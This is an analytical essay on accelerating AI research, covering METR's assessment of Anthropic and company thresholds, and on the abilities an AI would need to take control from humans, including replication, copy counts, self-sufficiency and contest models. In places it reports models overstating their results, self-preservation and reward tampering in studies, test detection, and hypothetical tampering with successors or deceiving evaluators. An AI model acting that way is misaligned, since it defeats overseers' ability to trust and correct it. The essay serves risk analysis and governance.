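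Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. Companies were rapidly adding computing power in the years that the data cover, and some software improvements help only at large scale, so r could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses outsiders whose ideas the field borrowed.

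Economists have checked the model only against growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it predicts infinite progress in a finite time if r stays above 1. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so any explosion would end, but nobody knows how capable AI would be by then.

Treating better software simply as more researchers is also a problem, because a million mediocre physicists might never do the work of one Einstein. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so those that still need people become bottlenecks. For a capability threshold, reducing the share of tasks that only people can do matters more than greater efficiency.

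### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

Ideas for better software usually have to be tested with experiments, which need computing power. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a million AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution between them. If this elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, scarce chips limit the useful research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would mean human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

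They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model produced an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computing power. The other produced −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would be useless without more computing power.

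The two versions differ in what they assume researchers need. Over the decade, computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. They would do this if computation could replace researchers, which is why one version gives an elasticity of 2.58. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model. Because the largest models also grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies would spend a growing share of their budgets on increasingly expensive experiments if they couldn't manage without them, so the same spending implies an elasticity near zero.

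The data don't show which of them is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

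The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that AI researchers might learn to do this better. But some improvements may look useless until someone tries them at full size. Training time could also become a bottleneck, since a frontier training run can take three months or more and hiring more researchers doesn't shorten it. Developers could partly avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

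### The strength of the loop before full automation

The simple r model applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is while people are still involved. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each one-point gain has required software about 15 per cent more efficient. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 15 per cent more effort should produce about 15 per cent more efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model one point better makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

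Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point since companies launched coding agents. In September 2026 they concluded that the self-improvement loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

This result is sensitive to the assumptions. Another estimate they list, which counts all kinds of improvement, has software efficiency growing tenfold a year. With that figure and the other assumptions unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

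An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at managing people or treating patients. Progress might also slow once the easy gains run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on parts of the research where AI may help less.

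### Replacing a researcher or speeding up progress

Companies can define a threshold for automated AI research by whose work AI can do, by how fast AI progresses, or by both. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 used both, with a separate level for each. One level was for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The other was for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate.

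OpenAI combined the two in its framework of April 2025. A model reached the "high" level if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. It reached the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 time for several months.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for AI that could replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. The policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold based on the speed of progress. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI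 automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

One advantage of a threshold based on replacing researchers is that a company can test for it before deploying AI in its research. But AI could greatly speed up people's work without replacing anyone. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not account for this possibility.

A threshold based on speed covers that possibility, but nobody can observe a faster rate until it has lasted for some time, which is why the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy matters. People can also disagree about the baseline for measuring a speedup and about what caused it. Doubling is not a special point either, because the rate of progress could double and then level off if r is below 1, or progress could be heading for an explosion while still only 1.5 times as fast as before.

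### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The best evidence on this comes from METR, which sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), by the website Bot Mutiny, reports that the team, equal to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

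The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR would not be surprised if the true value were near 1.3 or 3.

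Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders without data on those models would have found less acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

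The public can't check most of this reasoning. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR saw the redacted evidence and says much of it was open to several interpretations.

If the judgement is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each had been contributing half, software progress would have to triple for the total to double, and she allows for a range from two to three. Software progress depends in turn on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to make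 software progress two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to roughly ten. This is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become so productive would have bought much more computing power. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive, progress is about 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if research computing also quadruples. Allowing for that extra computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

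METR's finding about training compute doesn't address this, because Tadepalli is talking about the computing power used for experiments. Anthropic's threshold excludes acceleration that comes from computing power. But AI could still be called the underlying cause if it made the extra experiments worth buying, so whether the company has crossed the threshold may depend on how one counts computing power that AI made more valuable.

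### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's own statements changed within three months. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of this report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

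In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, and acting on a forecast is sensible if the alternative is to wait for proof. This basis also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without agreeing that AI had already doubled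 the company's speed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a company could have chosen to place itself on either side.

### Evidence against an explosion so far

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. It also reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a great deal changed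 in that month or he was using the term loosely for any help that AI gives to AI research.

Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator of acceleration. Anthropic's share passed 80 per cent by May 2026, so the two companies had similar shares but reported quite different rates of progress. A better indicator is the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that this rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

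Writing code is also different from having good ideas. In October, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. It let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. In an automated laboratory, an AI that built on such a report could waste a lot of expensive computing power.

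Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Because they knew of it, the test wasn't a good measure of invention. The same will happen to any test that uses a published discovery, so Epoch AI will need a supply of new tests. The result also comes from a single task, but it is compatible with METR's, because a laboratory can get much faster at running experiments and fixing bugs while people still supply the main ideas. If that is what's happening, the acceleration could level off once engineering is no longer the bottleneck, or continue if models get better at having ideas.

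### What faster progress would mean for the risk

Of the proposed thresholds, this one has the clearest rationale. At some point the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, and the model explains why crossing that point would change the course of AI development. Crossing it changes the speed of progress, but does not immediately give an AI that is very good at shortening training runs any more power over people. The danger comes from the systems that the AI helps to build, and from how little time people would have to deal with them.

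Faster AI progress could leave companies and governments much less time to respond. If progress were ten times as fast, a company that tested its models every three months would see two and a half years of progress at today's pace between tests, and a government would see forty years of it in a four-year term. AI could help some defences keep up by speeding up safety research and finding security holes for defenders to repair. But Chan and colleagues point out that other defences couldn't keep up, because even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to make it and deliver it to each patient.

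Automated research could also weaken control more directly. If AI does most of the work, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A system with goals of its own could then tamper with the training of its successors. This would be a step towards a takeover that needed no attack on the outside world, and it could happen while a company was still reporting ordinary progress. Faster progress could also give one company or state a decisive lead, though that wouldn't displace humanity unless its leaders then lost control of their AI.

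Self-sustaining improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for displacement. A software explosion could stop early, stay confined to coding and mathematics, or produce systems that do what people want. Without an explosion, human researchers could still build the same dangerous systems some years later, and gradual disempowerment could proceed with AI that improves at an ordinary pace.

It is also hard to measure from outside. METR needed weeks inside the company to estimate a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the company decided how much of the evidence others could see. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast software efficiency is growing, and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would improve estimates of r and make it harder for a company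 to choose the baseline that suits it.

A company that finds its progress accelerating should use the new speed rather than the old trend to estimate when its models will acquire the abilities needed to take control, but it can't learn from the acceleration what those abilities are.

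## What abilities would AI need to take control from humans?

Researchers can identify the abilities a takeover requires by supposing that humans have lost control and asking what the AI must have been able to do. This method excludes many of the abilities that an exam for AGI tests, such as an ear for music, because a takeover doesn't require them. Several people have drawn up lists this way, but they disagree about which abilities to include and whether an AI would need all of them or only one.

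### Superpowers and Carlsmith's three conditions

The best-known list is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He names six "cognitive superpowers", each far beyond human ability: improving AI, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on them, explains that strategy would help an AI achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and that skill at improving AI would let it raise its own intelligence.

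An AI might not need to start with all six superpowers, because one could supply others. A system that was superb at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader agreed that this makes AI research the most important superpower, but pointed out that a superhuman manipulator could get human researchers to do the work instead. A single superpower might therefore be enough, given time, but people would also have a chance to notice, since developing a better model takes a lot of computing power that someone has to pay for.

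Joseph Carlsmith sets a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with three conditions. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means having a model of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people. For example, the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

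AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets the second condition but not the third, because it plans its moves using a model of only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough for a language model to meet the second condition, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

AI may already meet part of the first condition. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was research that the best mathematicians had not managed, but mathematics alone gives little power over armies or governments. Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and that the power a skill confers can shift greatly as society and technology change. He deliberately set it low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He doubts that any good capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

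He considers these conditions far from sufficient for catastrophe. In 2021 he gave a 65 per cent chance that systems meeting all three would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, but only about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a year later he raised the latter to more than 10 per cent. His estimate for catastrophe is lower because it also requires that people build such systems, that the systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and that people fail to stop them.

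### AI that nobody can stop

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A prepotent technology could be a single agent or many programs, and it could become prepotent after people had started using it.

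Critch and Krueger describe three kinds of ability, each of which might be enough for AI to take control from humans. With technological autonomy, AI could outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. With enough replication speed, it could copy itself and use up physical resources before people had time to intervene. With enough social acumen, it could get nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. They therefore think that AI could threaten human existence without being AGI or superintelligent.

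Replication can let a less intelligent side win. A virus, for example, can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to overcome the immune system. But fast copying is not enough by itself. Computer worms have spread around the world within hours, and people have repaired their machines. A replicating AI would also have to adapt as people tried to remove it.

Prepotence is close to displacement, but Critch and Krueger note that people might still be able to steer the effects of a prepotent technology when they could no longer stop them. Critch and Krueger use a separate category for AI that would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans.

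### What extinction would take

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

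According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, both hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating without human support. The fourth is necessary because killing the last survivors would require further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer calls all four "capabilities", but having the objective is a propensity, and control of physical systems depends partly on what people have connected to the AI.

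In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that people who take power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

This example shows that a credible threat can achieve far more than the violence behind it. But the Germans already had an army in the Netherlands, and they lost the country five years later because others had gone on fighting. To displace humanity, an AI would have to ensure that nobody anywhere could reverse its victory. The bar for displacement is therefore well below RAND's but well above the bar for making one country surrender.

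### Does AI need every ability, or just one?

| Definition | Main abilities or conditions | How many are needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive superpowers | Improving AI, strategy, manipulation, hacking, technology, making money | Possibly one, if it can supply the others | AI takes over the world |
| Carlsmith's conditions | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | All three | Power-seeking by AI becomes a serious concern |
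| Prepotent AI | Technological autonomy, replication speed, social acumen | Any one might be enough | People can't stop the changes AI makes |
| RAND's requirements | Objective, control of physical systems, persuasion and concealment, carrying on without people | All four | Extinction |

The third column greatly affects where the threshold lies. As an illustration, if a future system had an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, it would have a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four of RAND's requirements and an 88 per cent chance of having at least one of the three abilities that could make it prepotent. In practice, abilities tend to improve together, which would bring the two figures closer, but the gap would still be large.

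Persuasion appears in every row, counting Carlsmith's examples of advanced capability, which makes sense because software has to rely on people for many things it can't do itself. Planning is more controversial. Critch and Krueger's definition would cover a mass of replicating programs with no plan. Carlsmith requires planning because a passive danger, such as nuclear contamination, may be hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. He thinks people would find it much easier to notice and contain harm from AI that didn't seek power. That is probably true of a single accident, but it is less clear for something that spreads as fast as a virus or for systems people have come to depend on.

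### Could human-level AI win by numbers?

These definitions are mostly about how good AI is at something. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI with roughly human abilities could take control from humans if there were very many copies of it. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate against humanity, and that each can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do.

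The large numbers come from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Anyone with enough chips to train a human-level system can use the same chips to run many copies. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Spending the training compute a second time would then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

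A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 320 million years of work, or one year's work by 320 million copies. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

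The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Karnofsky relies on a report by Ajeya Cotra, but his running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, so the table also gives the number of copies at ten times his cost.

| Training compute | Copies for a year at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Copies for a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
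| 10³⁰ FLOP | 320 million | 32 million |

Karnofsky's method gives only about 32,000 copies for 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that some laws use to identify the largest models. An organisation with 32,000 skilled workers who never slept could be formidable, but it wouldn't rival humanity in numbers. The same human-level model could therefore threaten civilisation or only do the work of a very productive company, depending on the available computing power.

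A company can also run AI on more computing power than it used for training. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers with all its computing power, a figure between those in the top and bottom rows of the table. Anyone applying Karnofsky's argument should therefore count all the chips that AI could use, including any it could rent, instead of looking only at how a model was trained.

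Unlike 320 million people, 320 million copies of one model would all have the same gaps in their knowledge and the same weaknesses, so a method that defeats one may defeat them all. The amateur who learned to beat the Go program KataGo could have used the same method against any number of copies. Identical copies might also have no shared goal to fight for if each is trying to finish a different customer's task.

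The copies would also lack bodies. Cold Takes asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. They could pay people on Earth, win them over or operate machines by remote control. This is a good reply to the idea that software can't be dangerous, but the outcome would then depend on how many people would help and how many machines AI could operate. The more helpers an AI needs, the more likely one of them is to expose it.

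Sienicki and Sienicki note that more limited systems can also be difficult to control if they are widely deployed or connected to important decisions.

### When AI no longer needs people

The last of RAND's requirements, the ability to carry on without humans, could itself be a threshold. Cotra proposes it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a more concrete milestone than AGI. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, robots, factories and power stations that support it.

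Taking control from humans would require a very wide range of abilities. Just to keep running, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the equipment that powered them. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build data centers to house them. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Ability alone wouldn't be enough, because an AI that could run a mine would still depend on human miners if it had no robots.

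Cotra points out that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. This assumes that it wants to survive. But AI could take control much earlier. If it still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories, it would have a strong reason to keep them, or at least their industry, going. It could still make every important decision itself, just as conquerors have usually wanted the people they conquered to keep farming. So self-sufficiency is close to a necessary condition for extinction by AI, but not for displacement.

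As long as AI depends on people for work such as repairing power lines or delivering spare parts, they have leverage because they could refuse to do it. They would lose that leverage if AI became self-sufficient. They could also lose it earlier, if they didn't realise that AI was taking control, or if each person depended on the AI more than it depended on any one of them.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks that AI could become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

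Lee's main reason is that progress in the physical world is slow. Robots still can't match the touch and precision of a human hand, and they break down too often. Six years earlier, he wrote about a delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but it still hadn't. He also emphasises unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

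Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of work, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. A sufficiently general system could also learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and by trial and error. She suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. She also thinks that very intelligent AI might develop small biological machines that would make ordinary robots unnecessary, though this is far harder to forecast.

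Part of the disagreement is about how many people AI would need for the tasks machines can't do. Lee expects machines to do as much as 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. These people would have to be spread around the world, because someone must be on site when, for example, a robot gets stuck in a Chilean mine. Even if AI made all the decisions and told people what to do through earpieces, he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

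She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people AI still needs. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions today. If it fell to a few thousand, AI could get by with a small group of people it had persuaded or coerced to help. This number would be a more useful warning than a date for full self-sufficiency, because people could watch it fall. The map would also show which jobs were worth reserving for humans.

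In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides automation into three stages. AI is adequate in a sector of the economy if the sector could still produce something without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when people only hinder it, as they now do in chess. Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy in AI research, and that supremacy could follow about three years later.

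Adequacy in producing chips, power and robots roughly corresponds to bare self-sufficiency. Cotra expects supremacy in production to come well after that. She thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI could trivially take over if it tried. A takeover could therefore become possible well before AI was self-sufficient, and it would keep getting easier afterwards.

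### Which abilities have researchers observed?

Most leading developers now test new models for abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues' list of these abilities includes deception, autonomous replication (a model's ability to create or maintain copies of itself), and situational awareness (its ability to use information about itself and its circumstances).

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies dealt with more than one property,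 so there were 25 assessments.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously in pursuit of goals | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Pursuing a wrong goal picked up in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in the reward given in training | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
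| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the property but has significant limitations. It doesn't mean that the risk is small. Uuk and colleagues gave loss of control the same overall rating. They chose influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results, so the weak ratings didn't come from picking unimpressive experiments.

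The main problem is that the settings were artificial. One study of self-preservation put 16 models into invented crises where they faced shutdown. Some acted to preserve themselves, but only a harmful act would protect their goals. They may have been solving the problem in front of them or playing a role. In another study, the worrying behaviour became much less common when researchers removed explicit information about a threat to the model's values.

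The evidence about cheating has a similar limitation. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. The models then sometimes tampered with their own reward without being trained to, and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. But this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and ordinary training might not produce it at all.

The evidence on autonomy comes largely from programming and other technical work, so it is a poor guide to whether a system could run a political campaign. The two studies of replication suggest opposite conclusions, and neither showed a system obtaining resources and keeping itself running for a long time against realistic obstacles.

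All these results are also old by the standards of AI. The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness is probably the most outdated. Even at the time, more generous scoring could have changed that verdict to "weakly plausible". By mid-2026, models that could tell when they were being tested had become a practical problem for safety testing.

Strong evidence that an AI had all eight properties still wouldn't show that it could take control. A takeover would require using many abilities at the same time, over a long period, and against people trying to stop it. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight properties into an overall estimate because no one has a tested model of how they work together. Several of the eight are also propensities rather than capabilities.

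The lack of proof is not very reassuring either, because no responsible researcher would give a system control of real infrastructure to see whether it could seize power. Uuk and colleagues suspect that evidence on the most dangerous properties may therefore never meet their highest standard. Policymakers who wait for a realistic demonstration of a complete takeover could end up waiting until a real one happens.

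### How well do these lists mark a threshold?

Working back from a takeover gives a clear reason for including each ability, which most definitions of AGI lack. But it doesn't determine how much of each ability is enough. Carlsmith sets the level at that of the best humans, but that level need not be a threshold. An AI slightly less persuasive than the best human speaker could still have more influence than any human speaker if it talked to millions of people at once.

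Prepotence describes the danger better than the other definitions, but only because Critch and Krueger define it as impossible to stop, so people could confirm that an AI was prepotent only by trying to stop it and failing. Carlsmith's conditions are easier to check in advance, but some systems that meet them may be harmless. RAND's requirements are stricter than displacement requires. All of these definitions describe takeover much better than gradual disempowerment, which may not require AI to deceive anyone or copy itself.

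Developers can test many of these abilities individually before releasing a model, but not the whole combination in realistic conditions. The results are also unusually easy for a model to distort, because the tested abilities include deception and situational awareness.

This suggests a lower threshold, the point at which a model could reliably deceive the people testing it. Crossing that point wouldn't give it the power to take over, but it would make the other measurements much less trustworthy. A developer would have to set its warning level well below that point, where models that try to hide their abilities still fail.

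Counting the people AI depends on doesn't require trusting a model's answers, because investigators can visit mines, factories and power stations. Companies might still exaggerate how many workers they need, but an entire supply chain is hard to fake. However, the count can't show when a takeover becomes possible, because AI could seize control while it still needed millions of people to work for it.

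## Does the threshold depend on the world as well as on the AI?

Whether AI could displace humanity depends partly on things that can change without any change in the AI, such as the number of people it depends on. A model on an isolated computer has the same capability as an identical model that runs a country's electricity grid, but only the second could cause a blackout. Some researchers conclude that no level of capability is dangerous in itself. If they are right, any threshold would depend on the state of the world, just as the water level at which a river floods a town depends on the height of the town's flood walls.

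### Capability compared with control

Sienicki and Sienicki write this comparison as a subtraction:

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI is what AI systems can bring about in a particular deployment. C_control is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The capability-control gap, G, is C_AI minus C_control. It can widen because AI improves or because control weakens, for example when a regulator loses its best engineers.

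The two quantities have no common unit, and rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't make them comparable. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as shorthand and say it supplies "neither a universal safety threshold nor a probability of an existential outcome". They allow that a particular set of safeguards might have a critical gap for a particular kind of behaviour, but give no number for it. A system past that point would have inadequate safeguards, but that alone would not amount to a catastrophe.

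A single figure for control could also be misleading. Suppose a hospital gets better at monitoring what an AI system writes but still lets it change drug doses without approval. Its overall control has improved, but the most dangerous route to harm is still open. Knowing whether the gap is growing or shrinking isn't enough either, because the gap's size also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki would usually keep separate requirements for different kinds of failure.

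Reliance on AI can reduce human control even if nobody gives up formal authority. A company may have the legal right and the means to switch off the AI system that runs its deliveries, but be unable to do without it because no one remembers how to plan the routes. Independent backup systems and staff who still know the work make it easier to switch the system off. If many organisations use the same model, they can also suffer the same error at the same time without any AI coordinating it.

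### A contest in which the threshold moves

A simple formula shows how a relative threshold could work. Economists use formulas of this kind for contests such as lobbying and war. Here it is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose AI of strength C tries to take control from defenders of strength D, and its chance of winning is

C^m / (C^m + D^m)

AI's chance depends only on the ratio of C to D and on the exponent m, which determines how much an advantage counts. If AI is 1.5 times as strong as the defence and m is 1, its chance is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. If m is 8, its chance is 25.6/26.6, or 96 per cent.

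| AI strength relative to the defence | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 96% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.6% |

With m at 8, a smooth rise in capability produces a sharp rise in risk around the point where the two sides are equal. But the defenders can move that point. If they double their strength, an AI that had a 96 per cent chance of winning now has a 9 per cent chance. Sienicki and Sienicki use a different S-shaped curve to argue similarly that several changes can together cause a steep rise in harm without a mathematical jump. They don't fit their curve to data, and nobody has measured C, D or m for a struggle between AI and humans.

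The exponent is likely to be high if many small encounters decide the outcome. Someone who wins 60 per cent of single rounds wins a match of 101 rounds about 98 per cent of the time, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The exponent would be lower if a single accident, such as an engineer happening to notice a strange message, could decide the outcome. With a low exponent there would be no sharp threshold, but weaker AI would still be dangerous. If the exponent m is 1, AI half as strong as the defence wins a third of the time.

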